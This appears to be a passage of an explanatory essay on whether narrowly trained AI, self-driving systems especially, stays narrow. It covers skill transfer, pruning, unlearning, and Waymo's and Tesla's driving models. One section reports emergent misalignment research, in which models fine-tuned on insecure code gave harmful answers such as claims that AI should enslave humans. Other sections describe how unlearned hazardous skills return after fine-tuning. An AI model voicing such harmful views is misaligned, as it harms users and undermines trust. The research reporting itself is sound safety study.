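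But Qwen had learned to read, calculate and interpret diagrams long before it played Snake. A network trained from scratch on Snake alone could not read the geometry questions. During the games, Qwen wrote out its reasoning before choosing a move, and its instructions included hints such as calculating the distance to the nearest apple. Most of the improvement remained without the hints. The games most likely gave the model practice in using skills it already had, especially spatial reasoning and working in steps.

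Narrow training can also change a broad model's behaviour for the worse. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful answers, including claims that AI should enslave humans, to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The original GPT-4o gave no harmful answers to these questions. The researchers call the effect emergent misalignment and first described it in 2025 in *Emergent Misalignment*.

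The control experiments help show what the base model contributed. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class about security, training on the same code did not have this effect. The only difference was the apparent motive for writing the code, and a model could not respond to that difference unless it had already learned something about helpful and malicious people. The effect was also strongest in the most capable models, appearing in about half of GPT-4.1's answers and almost never in weaker models.

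Studies of models' internal activity also suggest that the broad behaviour was already available before the narrow training. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment in which researchers isolated a single pattern of activity associated with the misbehaviour. When they added this pattern to a normal model, up to half of its answers became misaligned, and removing it from a misaligned model stopped the misbehaviour. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites Soligo and colleagues, who found that different narrow datasets, such as bad medical advice and risky financial advice, led to nearly the same pattern. They argue that it is easier for training to make a model misbehave in general than in only one area.

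*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that training on lists of numbers can also make a model misaligned. The lists came from a model that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code, and the effect persisted even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Lists of numbers can't teach a model what it means to enslave humanity, so the second model must have learned that in its earlier training.

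Fine-tuning didn't give Betley and colleagues' models any new abilities. GPT-4o could already write a speech in favour of enslaving humans, and fine-tuning made it do so unprompted. Xie and colleagues' model did get better at some tasks, but it could already partly do them. In both cases, a small amount of narrow training had wide effects because the model was already broad. A company that fine-tunes a foundation model on driving therefore can't assume that only the model's driving has changed.

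### Broad ability from narrow data alone

No published experiment seems to show a network becoming broadly competent after learning from narrow data alone. The closest cases involve training on abstract patterns, which can prepare a network to learn other things.

In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), Lee, Han and colleagues first trained language models on grids of cells whose states change according to the states of their neighbours. Each sequence of grids followed its own randomly generated rule, so a model had to work out the rule from the earlier grids to predict the next one. They then trained the same models on ordinary text. The largest model learned from text up to 1.6 times as fast as one trained from scratch, and reached about 6% lower perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token. Training first on grids also worked better than training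 first on ten times as much text.

The effect on reasoning was smaller. A medium-sized model's score on school mathematics problems rose from 36.6% to 37.9% when given 32 attempts at each problem. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) also finds that simple computer-generated patterns can give models useful skills that they learn poorly from ordinary text, and that the benefits last through later fine-tuning.

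The models learned no English from the grids. Lee and colleagues' largest model still needed up to 98 billion tokens of text, about 600 times the amount of grid data. Although the grid data was narrow in subject, it contained an enormous variety of rules, which favours general methods over memorised answers.

Evo 2, a model trained on DNA rather than text, comes closer to general learning. In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) gave it abstract puzzles written in the four letters of the genetic code. It could infer a pattern from examples in its prompt, and it improved steadily with more examples, much as language models do. But someone had to translate every puzzle into DNA letters, and Evo 2 can't learn about a subject that nobody translates for it.

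Road footage is also full of patterns, so a driving network might give a language model a similar head start. But a developer would still have to train the network on English, and then it would no longer be trained only on driving.

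## Can a strong narrow system be built without a general one?

A network trained only on driving footage will probably stay narrow, but it might also drive badly. Some tasks that look narrow seem to require most of what a person knows. Researchers call a task "AI-complete" if solving it fully would take general intelligence. If driving is AI-complete, no narrow system can drive excellently, and the first speaker's reassurance would apply only to mediocre cars.

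### Tasks thought to need general intelligence

Fanya Montalvo coined the term "AI-complete", which was in print by 1987, by analogy with "NP-complete". A fast method for any one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them. Likewise, a machine that fully solved one AI-complete task could solve the rest.

Translation is a traditional example. In "The piano wouldn't go through the door because it was too wide", "it" is the piano, so French needs "il". If "wide" is changed to "narrow", "it" is the door, and French needs "elle". A translator has to know something about pianos and doors to choose. Driving is usually listed too, since a driver may meet a funeral procession, or a police officer waving cars onto the pavement.

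Nobody has proved that any of these tasks is AI-complete. A proof would need an exact definition of the task, and "drive safely" doesn't have one. Similar predictions have failed. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter expected that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion in 1997.

AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a counterexample from science. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and measuring one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Predicting the shape from the chain alone had been an open problem for over 50 years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a blind test on proteins whose shapes had not yet been published. AlphaFold's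 median error for the protein backbone was 0.96 ångströms (ten-millionths of a millimetre), less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method's error was 2.8 ångströms.

AlphaFold learned only from protein structures and sequences. Its developers built much knowledge about geometry and evolution into the network's design. To get more training data, they used one version of the network to predict shapes for about 350,000 more sequences, then trained a new network on the most confident predictions together with the measured shapes. During training, they also hid parts of the sequences for the network to fill in. These extra tasks helped, and all of them involved only proteins.

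Chess and protein folding show that a narrow system can be superb at a very hard task. But unlike driving, both tasks have inputs that contain nearly all the information the system needs, and a definite way to mark the answer. Translation is also a less encouraging precedent for narrow AI, because many of today's good translation systems are language models, which are fairly general.

### Hard skills built from easier ones

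*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) points out that the best system in almost any field is now a general one. The best coding models, for example, can also answer questions about Roman history and suggest recipes. Developers may build general systems only because it's convenient to sell one model for many uses. Or there may be narrow skills that a network can't learn efficiently without learning other things too.

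Michaud and colleagues looked for such a skill in a puzzle made of zeros and ones. The parity of a group of digits is 0 if the number of ones is even and 1 if it is odd. Each puzzle has some switches followed by a row of digits. Each switch has its own fixed set of positions in the row, and the network must give the parity of the digits at all the positions belonging to the switches that are on. The network gets only puzzles and their correct answers, so it has to learn which positions belong to which switch.

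Suppose there are two switches and the row is 1 0 1 1 0 0. Switch A has positions 1 and 4, and switch B has positions 3 and 6.

| Switches on | Digits that count | Number of ones | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 3 | 1 |

When both switches are on, the answer is also the parity of the two separate answers, 0 and 1, so a network that can already do the two simple tasks has little left to learn.

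The main experiment used four switches, each with four positions in a row of 64 digits. The composite task, with all four switches on, depended on 16 digits. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of the four simple tasks and the composite one, so only a fifth of the examples were of the composite task. Within 2 billion examples, 27 of the 40 learned the composite task, and most of those needed fewer than 200 million. Another 40 networks trained on the composite task alone, and none learned it within 2 billion examples.

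The reason is that a partial solution to a parity task doesn't improve accuracy. Changing any one of the 16 digits flips the answer, so a network that has found 15 of the positions still does no better than chance. Training works by small improvements, and this task offers almost none. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64 but only 635,376 ways to choose four, so the simple tasks replace one impractically large search with four much smaller ones.

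If the network builds the hard skill out of the easy ones, an extra layer should help, because the first layer can work out the simple answers and the second can combine them. With one hidden layer instead of two, 19 of 40 networks learned the composite task, and they learned it more slowly. Single-layer networks still did worse when the layer was widened to give them as many adjustable values as the two-layer networks. But even single-layer networks benefited from the simple tasks, so having a second layer to combine the answers isn't the whole explanation.

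Michaud and colleagues warn that their task is "fairly contrived" and that real tasks may not show such strong effects. They add that in many fields, developers can train a good specialised model on data from that field alone. They give the example of a self-driving car, which doesn't need a large collection of text.

The "broad" training in this experiment was also very narrow, since it consisted of only five parity tasks. The networks needed the components of the skill, and a developer can often supply those from within the same subject. A driving company, for example, could train its system on many empty roads and simple turns as well as hard junctions. Self-play does something similar for game engines, because the engine starts as a beginner playing another beginner, and its opponent improves as it does. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games,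 successes with self-play have revived interest in training AI systems on easy tasks before hard ones. Developers had mostly neglected the idea because well-ordered lessons are difficult to find.

Language models offer a more realistic test of whether skills build on each other. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) followed models with 410 million to 13 billion adjustable values through pretraining. It tested simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running" or putting a word in capitals, and composite ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". Different models learned the tasks in much the same order. In 54 of 76 cases, the models learned a composite task no earlier than its components.

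That leaves 22 exceptions, including three in which the model could do the composite task before it could do either component. Liu and colleagues also didn't remove the simple tasks from the training data, so they can't tell whether the models needed them to learn the composite ones. Their results fit the idea that skills build on each other but don't show that a strong coding model has to learn Roman history.

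### Cutting a general model down

If a narrow skill does need broad training, a company could train a general model and then delete what it doesn't want. Pruning means removing parts of a network, such as individual neurons (small units that each combine many inputs into one output). To decide which to remove, Michaud and colleagues give each part g an ablation score:

$$s_g = \left|\,\text{average error without } g \;-\; \text{average error with } g\,\right|$$

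A neuron's score is how much the error rises when that neuron is removed, measured only on the task to be kept. If the error is 1.30, and removing one neuron raises it to 1.31 while removing another raises it to 1.80, their scores are 0.01 and 0.50. The neuron with the lower score is removed first. Testing every part of a large model this way would take too long, so the scores are estimated from how quickly the error changes as a part's values shrink.

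Pruning would make a model narrow if each skill had its own neurons. To test whether this is the case, researchers trained parity networks on two separate families of tasks, then tried to prune away the composite task from one family while keeping the composite task from the other. Performance on the wanted task dropped quickly, but a little more training on that task restored it. In many networks, this training also partly restored the unwanted task, even though it wasn't part of the training. The two skills shared neurons, and how entangled they were depended on the network's random starting values.

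A penalty called the group lasso can separate them. The researchers continued training on the wanted task alone, but with an extra term in the quantity that training reduces:

$$\text{error} + \lambda \sum_{g} \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} \theta_i^2}$$

- g is a group of adjustable values, here all those going into and out of one neuron.
- θ is an adjustable value in the group.
- λ sets the strength of the penalty.

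A neuron with two values, 3 and 4, adds 5 to the sum. Halving both values lowers the sum by 2.5, halving them again lowers it by another 1.25, and the reduction per unit of shrinkage stays the same all the way to zero. The values of a neuron that contributes little to the wanted task therefore tend to shrink to zero, and deleting the neuron then does no harm. After this treatment, the researchers could prune the parity networks much more heavily, and the unwanted task no longer came back.

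The main alternative to pruning is distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". Companies often use it to make a model small enough to run on a phone or, in Waymo's case, in a car. The student learns from the teacher's full set of probabilities. If the teacher gives a blurred digit a 90% chance of being a 6 and an 8% chance of being a 0, the student learns that the two look alike, which it couldn't learn from the label "6" alone.

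Michaud and colleagues compared these methods on handwritten digits, aiming for a small network that could recognise the even digits with 97% accuracy. For a given network size, both versions of pruning needed fewer examples than distillation or training from scratch. Only aggressive pruning reliably produced a network with fewer than 25 hidden neurons. The group lasso was tricky to use because the results depended heavily on its settings.

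They then tried to make a language model that specialised in Python code by pruning Llama-3.2-1B, a small general model from Meta, and training it further on Python files. At the same size and with the same amount of Python data, the pruned model predicted code much better than models trained from scratch, and better than models trained to imitate a larger Llama model. This comparison leaves out the enormous amount of compute used to train Llama, so pruning saves compute only for someone who already has a general model or can download one.

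In the same experiment, deleting parts of the model at random worked about as well as deleting the lowest-scoring parts, once the model had been trained further. Llama's knowledge of Python doesn't seem to be in a separate set of neurons, or at least these scores don't identify one.

The researchers didn't check what else the pruned Llama could still do. They made a smaller model that was good at Python, but not necessarily one that was good only at Python. *Pruning General Large Language Models into Customized Expert Models* (2025) describes another pruning method, which turns a general model into a smaller expert in a particular language, field or task while preserving most of its general abilities. That is a benefit for a company, but it doesn't help someone who wants the expert to be narrow.

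### Why unlearned skills come back

Unlearning aims to remove a chosen skill from a trained model while keeping its other skills. The simplest method is to fine-tune the model to predict the unwanted material badly and the rest well. Another trains it to give all possible next words equal probability when the unwanted subject comes up. A third, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), pushes the model's internal activity on that subject towards a random pattern.

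Skills removed in these ways usually return after a little fine-tuning. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether better unlearning would solve the problem. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English only. Then they trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model on text in both languages until their outputs were almost identical, which made the unlearning perfect as judged by behaviour. But when they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the originally bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only one.

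They also trained a new network, starting from random values, to imitate the same English-only model. The new network took about as long to learn Korean as the English-only model did. Two networks that behaved the same way could therefore become very different after a little more training. They found the same pattern in models that had to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division.

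Lee and colleagues used this result to improve unlearning. They applied an ordinary unlearning method to a model, the teacher, then distilled it into a fresh network, the student. The student copied the teacher's behaviour, which no longer showed the unwanted skill, but it didn't copy the hidden values that would have let the skill return. In some tests the student resisted relearning nearly as well as a model whose training data had never included the subject. But the student can't be much better than its teacher. RMU had cut the arithmetic model's accuracy on the wanted problems to 62%, compared with 80% for the method that evens out guesses, and distillation gave worse results after RMU than after the other method.

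Training a fresh network is expensive, so they also tried damaging the old one and repairing it:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable values, N is random noise and β sets the size of the noise. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old network to wipe out. The damaged network then learns from the undamaged one by distillation. With a higher α, the removal lasts better but the repair takes more computing. At its strongest setting, the method matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60–80% of the computing that retraining takes, and it required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. On Gemma-2-2B, a ready-made model from Google, it lowered scores on a broad exam by about 5% on average, possibly because the researchers repaired that model with very little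 text.

Pruning saves data because the smaller network keeps values that the general model has already learned. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that unwanted skills survive in those same values. If so, the method that needs the least data to make a specialist is also one of the least reliable for keeping it narrow. Neither team ran the other's test, so how much this matters for pruned language models is still unknown.

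### Keeping a skill in a removable part

Newer methods plan for the removal before training starts. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 254 million adjustable values on Wikipedia and reserved a small part of each layer for biology. Training on articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved part. For some of the other articles, the researchers switched that part off so that the model learned to work without it. Training on the rest could change any of the values. After training, they set the reserved values to zero.

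The model needed 92 million tokens of biology to catch up with an ordinary model, while a model treated with RMU needed 13 million. It did as well as a model trained on data from which the researchers had removed biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Training it took about 5% more computing to reach the same general ability.

Reserving a part of the model also makes labelling mistakes less harmful. In an experiment with English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they deleted the part reserved for Spanish, the remaining model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about one million tokens of it. Once the reserved part had learned some Spanish from the labelled stories, training on the unlabelled ones mostly changed that part too.

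Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave one model four removable modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A developer can switch each module on or off, which gives 16 versions from a single training run. In models with up to 5 billion parameters, switching a module off gave results close to those of filtering its subject out of the training data. With larger models, both methods made the removed subjects harder to predict and harder to restore with a fixed amount of fine-tuning. That fine-tuning used only about half a million tokens, and Roland and colleagues expect a more determined attacker to recover part of the skill. They also haven't tested whether the separation survives the further training that turns a model into a chatbot.

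Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with deliberate suppression. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text, then used some of it once every 50 training steps to make the model worse at predicting medical text. The table shows how many tokens of medical papers each model needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

| Adjustable values | Filtering documents | Filtering single tokens | Filtering documents, then RMU | Filtering documents, with suppression |
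|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.16 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

Suppression made the largest model about 20 times as hard to retrain as filtering alone, and its advantage grew with the size of the model. It is still a weak barrier in absolute terms, because 2 million tokens is about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion the largest model was trained on. But predicting the text of medical papers is easier than passing a medical exam, and the suppressed model still did worse than the filtered one on medical questions after considerably more fine-tuning.

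### How the methods compare

The studies used different models, subjects and tests, so the amounts in the last column are comparable only within a study.

| Method | What it preserves | What it removes | Retraining that restores the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch on narrow data | The narrow skill, if the network can learn it that way | Nothing, because the model never learned other subjects | Probably about as much as teaching a new network |
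| Pruning | The chosen skill, after some further training | Much of the model's size, and other skills unreliably | Very little in many parity networks; after the group lasso, the skill did not return |
| Unlearning with RMU | Most other skills | The skill's visible effects | 13 million tokens for Shilov and colleagues |
| Unlearning, then distillation | Most of what the teacher still does well | The skill and most of its hidden traces | Nearly as much as after filtering, in the best cases |
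| Removable parts | Almost everything else, for slightly more computing | The labelled subject, and much of what the labels missed | 92 million tokens for Shilov and colleagues, the same as after strict filtering |
| Filtering with suppression | Most other skills, with some damage to biology | Medicine | 2.09 million tokens for Glarou and Jaggi, against 0.10 million after filtering alone |

Most of these methods remove one subject from a general model. A model without virology can still write software and discuss contracts, so it remains general. To make a model that could only drive, a developer would have to remove nearly everything else it knew, including subjects that nobody had thought to list. Pruning and distillation on driving data alone come closer to producing such a model, but tests of these methods on language models measured only the skill the researchers wanted to keep.

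Whether anyone can extract a strong specialist from a general model may depend on what makes the model general. Michaud and colleagues describe two possibilities. The model may be a large collection of separate mechanisms, each for its own kind of task, in which case it should be possible to move only the few that matter for driving into a small network. Or its abilities may come from a single method of thinking that it applies to everything. A specialist as good as the general model would then need that method too, and could probably use it for more than driving.

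## Are self-driving systems still narrow?

Premise 2 of the first speaker's argument is that a self-driving car's training data covers only roads and driving. This was a fair description for most of the industry's history. Michaud and colleagues may be right that driving doesn't require a large collection of text, but Waymo and Tesla, among others, now build their driving systems partly from models that learned from the internet. How narrow their cars are depends on how much of this general learning ends up in the car and what the car can do with it.

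### From separate modules to a single network

Engineers traditionally divided the work of driving among separate modules. A perception module finds objects in data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses). A prediction module estimates where each object will go next, and a planning module chooses a path. Many systems also rely on a detailed map made in advance. Engineers can test each module by itself, which makes faults fairly easy to trace.

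The weakness of a modular system is that its modules pass on only the information that somebody thought to include. Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *EMMA* that experts design the interfaces between modules around the situations they expect. Suppose the perception module reports each object's type, position, size and speed. A car on fire then reaches the planner as "vehicle, 4.6 metres long, not moving". The flames are in the camera image, but the report has no field for them, so the planner can't respond to them.

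An end-to-end network avoids this by computing a path directly from sensor data. During training, an error in the path adjusts every part of the network, including the parts that process the images, so any visible detail that improves the driving can influence the path. The idea dates back at least to 1988, when a small network called ALVINN turned camera images into steering.

Tesla switched to this design for city streets in version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software (FSD). According to the company's release notes, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2024.15.15* (2024), a single network trained on millions of video clips replaced over 300,000 lines of hand-written code. Electrek (2025) reported that Tesla also moved navigation and routing into the network with version 14.

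An end-to-end network trained only on driving is still narrow in the first speaker's sense. It can learn about burning cars only from footage of them, and even a large fleet films very few. Internet data contains many more images of fires, along with text about them, which is the main reason Waymo's researchers tried starting from a model trained on it.

### EMMA, a language model that drives

Hwang and colleagues, who work at Waymo, built EMMA from Gemini 1.0 Nano-1, a small early version of Google's Gemini. Gemini takes in images and text and produces text, so they turned driving into a question that it could answer in writing:

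$$O_{\text{trajectory}} = G(T_{\text{intent}},\, T_{\text{ego}},\, V)$$

- G is Gemini, after fine-tuning on driving.
- V is video from cameras all around the car.
- T_intent is an instruction from a navigation program, such as "turn left".
- T_ego is a list of the car's recent positions, written out as numbers.
- O_trajectory is a list of the positions the car should take next, also written as numbers.

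In one example, the car is moving at about 4 metres per second and has to go straight. The model outputs 25 pairs of numbers, which give the car's planned position every fifth of a second for the next five seconds. The first pair is 0.83 metres ahead, and the last is 31.83 metres ahead and 22 centimetres to one side. Other software turns this path into steering and acceleration. To train the model, the researchers needed only recordings of where cars had gone.

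They also trained EMMA to write down its reasons, which improved its planning by 6.7%. It describes the scene, lists the positions of the important objects and what they are doing, and picks one of 12 decisions, such as "Brake, then keep low speed." Picking a decision improved planning by 3.0% by itself, while describing the scene made no difference to the driving. The model planned about equally well when it wrote the path first and the reasons afterwards, so the benefit may have come more from training on these descriptions than from reasoning before each decision.

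One experiment measured what Gemini's earlier training contributed. On nuScenes, a public benchmark of short recorded drives, a model sees two seconds of driving and predicts the car's positions over the next three. The table shows the average distance between the predicted and actual positions.

| Model | What it learned before nuScenes | Average error | Error at 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMMA, random starting values | Nothing | 0.37 m | 0.63 m |
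| Ego-MLP, which sees only the car's own past motion | Nothing | 0.35 m | 0.59 m |
| EMMA | Gemini's general training | 0.32 m | 0.54 m |
| EMMA+ | Gemini's general training and Waymo's driving data | 0.29 m | 0.48 m |

Gemini's training reduced the error by about 14%. This is weaker evidence for general knowledge than it sounds, because a network given no view of the road did better than a version of EMMA that started from random values. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that many nuScenes scenes can be solved trivially by continuing the car's past motion. The benchmark's training set also contains only six hours of driving, and Gemini's training might matter less to a company with far more data.

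Waymo trained EMMA+ on over 200,000 hours of its own recordings, about 23 years of continuous driving. On a harder test, which covered the next five seconds of driving, EMMA without this data had an error of 0.68 metres, compared with 0.63 for Wayformer, a specialised model. With the extra data and written reasoning, the error fell to 0.54 metres, even though EMMA used only cameras and Wayformer had the advantage of inputs that relied heavily on lidar. EMMA was still improving when the researchers ran out of recordings, so its general knowledge had not replaced the need for driving data.

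Average errors are also a poor measure of how a system handles rare events, where general knowledge ought to help most. The evidence on these consists of individual cases. For example, EMMA slowed down for a squirrel, although nobody had trained it to detect squirrels. EMMA was also up to 10% more accurate at listing the lanes ahead when the format had punctuation and linking words like those in ordinary writing, which is a clearer sign that it was still using what Gemini had learned about language.

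Hwang and colleagues call EMMA a "generalist", but they mean that one model can do several driving tasks. Training it to plan, detect objects and trace lanes together made it 5.5% better at detecting objects and 2.4% better at tracing lanes than models trained on one task each. The improvement in planning, 1.4%, was within the margin of error. The researchers didn't test whether EMMA could still do anything unrelated to driving.

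EMMA was not ready to drive a car by itself. It could take in at most four video frames, so it had almost no memory of what had just happened, and it couldn't use lidar or radar. Nothing guaranteed that the reasons it wrote matched the path it chose. A version optimised for speed made three decisions a second, so a car travelling at 50 km/h would cover 4.6 metres between decisions. Waymo presented EMMA as research and said similar methods could improve a larger driving system.

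### How Waymo's system works

A year later, in December 2025, the company described such a system. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* explains the design of its foundation model, which has three main parts, and of the software that checks the model's output in the car:

1. The sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. It produces a list of objects and their properties, along with embeddings, which are strings of numbers that capture details the list leaves out. This part handles quick reactions.
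2. The driving vision-language model looks at the camera images and interprets unusual situations. Waymo trained it using Gemini and fine-tuned it on driving.
3. The world decoder takes the results from both. It predicts what other road users will do, draws a detailed map and proposes trajectories, meaning paths for the car over the next few seconds.
4. A separate validation layer in the car checks each trajectory that the learned model proposes.

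Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire. The sensor fusion encoder may detect that the lane beside the vehicle is clear, so a car guided only by available space would drive past. The vision-language model can identify the fire as a reason not to, and send a signal that prompts the car to turn around or take another route. The world decoder must still find a suitable path, and the validation layer must accept it.

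General knowledge helps the car understand what things mean, but adds very little steering skill here. The car's sensors can't supply that understanding. Lidar, for example, measures the shape of a burning car but not the danger of standing next to it. Engineers could teach a narrow network about fire with staged or simulated examples, but they would have to do the same for fallen power lines, funeral processions and anything else they could think of. The general model may also cover cases they never thought of. Waymo doesn't report how often the vision-language model changes what the car does, so its practical importance is hard to judge.

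Waymo trains the whole model end to end, but the model still has to produce readable lists of objects and lanes, as the older modules did. The validation layer can use these lists to check the trajectory. EMMA could go from images to a path without them, which made its decisions harder to verify.

The full model is too large to run in a car. Waymo first adapts it into three "teacher" models, one each for driving, simulating traffic and criticising the car's driving, then distils each teacher into a smaller student. The driving student runs in the car, and its structure mirrors that of the large model.

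The three jobs also support each other. The driver is trained in the simulator through reinforcement learning. The critic finds moments in recordings from real streets when the car drove poorly, Waymo generates better alternatives, and the driver is trained on those. The sole purpose of all this training is to produce safe, comfortable and lawful driving.

### Practising in generated worlds

Waymo also brings general models into its training through the simulator. In February 2026, it introduced the Waymo World Model, which is built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments. According to Waymo, most self-driving companies train their simulators only on their own road recordings. Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied collection of videos, so it can depict things that Waymo's cars have never encountered, such as a tornado, an elephant, a flooded street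 with furniture floating in it and a pedestrian dressed as a dinosaur.

Genie 3 produces only video, so Waymo trained it further to generate matching lidar data. Engineers can change a scene by asking in words for snow or darkness, rearranging the road and traffic, or replaying a real journey with the car making a different choice. They can also turn ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car would have sensed there.

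A driving model trained in these simulated worlds still gets, in a literal sense, only driving data, even when a scene includes an elephant on the road. But the knowledge used to create that data came from much more general video. A very general simulator can therefore help to train a narrow driving model without ever having to leave the data centre.

The driver can also learn the simulator's mistakes. Vafa and colleagues found that models can predict routes or orbits very well despite having learned a false map or a meaningless law of gravity. Similarly, a generated elephant may look right but move wrongly. Waymo shows many generated scenes but no measurements of how closely the behaviour in them matches real life.

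### Tesla's FSD v15 and its rivals

Tesla began releasing version 15 of its software to some customers on November 21, 2026. Faisal (2026), in *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim*, quotes release notes that describe an upgrade to "every part of the end-to-end driving network". The most relevant change is a new vision encoder, the part that turns camera images into an internal description of the scene. Tesla trained the encoder on millions of internet videos and also uses it in its robotaxis and in Optimus, its humanoid robot.

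Faisal sums this up as "one model, three machines", which goes too far. An encoder only interprets images, and each machine needs other parts to choose what to do. Sharing an encoder doesn't enable a car to fold laundry or prove that the robot has broad skill. Before the release, Electrek's *Tesla says FSD v15 is a ‘step-change,’ Optimus sells in 2027* reported Musk's admission that no Optimus robots were doing useful work at Tesla. But a driving company that builds an encoder for a robot as well as a car has reason to make it represent cups and door handles, which the company would otherwise have left out.

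The network has also grown. In April, Tesla North's *Tesla FSD v15* (2026) reported that Musk had promised a model ten times as large. 凤凰网 (2026), a Chinese news site, cites Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, as saying that the network has grown from about 1 billion adjustable values to about 10 billion. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model that improved at geometry after playing Snake, has about 7 billion. Tesla's network is therefore large enough to hold a good deal of general knowledge, if its training provided any.

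According to Elluswamy, the model that steers the car also draws Reality View, a moving picture of the car and its surroundings on the dashboard screen. The picture includes buildings, trees and street signs, though Anderson noticed that kerbs and lane markings sometimes change shape (*Tesla's FSD Update Looks Like Something Out Of A Video Game*, 2026). To draw this, the model has to represent much more of the street than steering alone requires, though not very accurately.

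Tesla also says that the new encoder cuts the rate of critical interventions, in which the driver has to take over to prevent something serious, by a factor of 25. Nedelea points out in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that the company gave no starting figure. The improvement could be from 100 miles between interventions to 2,500, or from 10,000 to 250,000. Faisal cites an Electrek estimate of roughly 50,000 miles for v15, which implies about 2,000 for the previous version. Without Tesla's own figures, the claim is almost no evidence of how much the broader training data helped.

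Other companies have taken similar approaches. In January 2026 the chip maker Nvidia released Alpamayo 1, a model with about 10 billion adjustable values that writes out its reasoning and proposes a trajectory. Nvidia built it on one of its own vision-language models and offers it mainly for carmakers to download and distil into a model small enough to run in a car. In 2024 the British company Wayve had already shown LINGO-2, a model that drove on public roads while explaining its decisions in words.

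In late 2025, the Chinese carmaker XPeng announced a second version of its driving model that no longer translates images into words before acting. XPeng scheduled the model for customers' cars in 2026 and also intended it for robotaxis and humanoid robots. So a company can remove language from its system and still make the system broader in other ways.

### Five ways to be narrow

Whether these systems count as narrow depends on whether one looks at their data, internal knowledge, training objective, outputs or operational design domain. The operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which an automated driving system is designed to work. The table compares an older kind of end-to-end network with Waymo's and Tesla's systems.

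| | Network trained only on driving | Waymo's driving teacher | Waymo's onboard student | Tesla FSD v15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Data** | Road footage | Driving data, on top of Gemini's general training | The teacher's outputs and driving data; starting point undisclosed | Driving data and millions of internet videos |
| **Internal knowledge** | Traffic | Probably much of what Gemini learned | Unknown, probably much less than the teacher's | Probably a lot about how things look; the rest is unknown |
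| **Objective** | Driving | Driving | Matching the teacher and driving well | Driving and drawing the scene |
| **Outputs** | A path or steering commands | Paths, predictions, maps and warnings | Mainly a path, which other software checks | Driving commands and a picture for the screen |
| **Operational design domain** | Varies | None, since it stays in the data centre | Areas that Waymo has approved, with no driver | Almost anywhere, with a driver supervising |

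Premise 2 is now false for both companies when it comes to data. The teacher's data is very broad, and Tesla's internet videos presumably show many things unrelated to roads. The first speaker can no longer argue that a modern car must be narrow because it was trained only on road data, and has to rely on the other four rows.

The training objective is narrow in every column. A narrow objective keeps developers focused on driving, but it doesn't remove what a model learned earlier. Fine-tuning Gemini on driving should remove even less than the unlearning methods did, because it isn't intended to remove anything.

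Engineers and regulators discuss the operational design domain more than any other row, but it has the least to do with general AI. It limits where and when a system drives, so it is a limit within one task. Tesla's is far wider than Waymo's. Tessie's *Version 2026.15.7* reproduces release notes in which Tesla says its software can drive a car "almost anywhere" under supervision. Waymo's cars drive without anyone ready to take over, so they have more autonomy in fewer places. A system that could drive alone on every road in the world, in any weather, would have an unlimited operational design domain but could still only drive.

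A company can also change this limit without modifying the network. The car stays inside its service area because its software contains a map of where it may go, even though its driving skill doesn't end at the boundary. Someone can redraw that map in an afternoon.

### Why the car differs from its teacher

Suppose Waymo's teacher model still contained everything Gemini learned about contract law. If engineers put the same model in a car and let it output only trajectories, it couldn't use that knowledge. But someone with access to the model could remove that limit, and if the model came from Gemini, it may still be able to write text.

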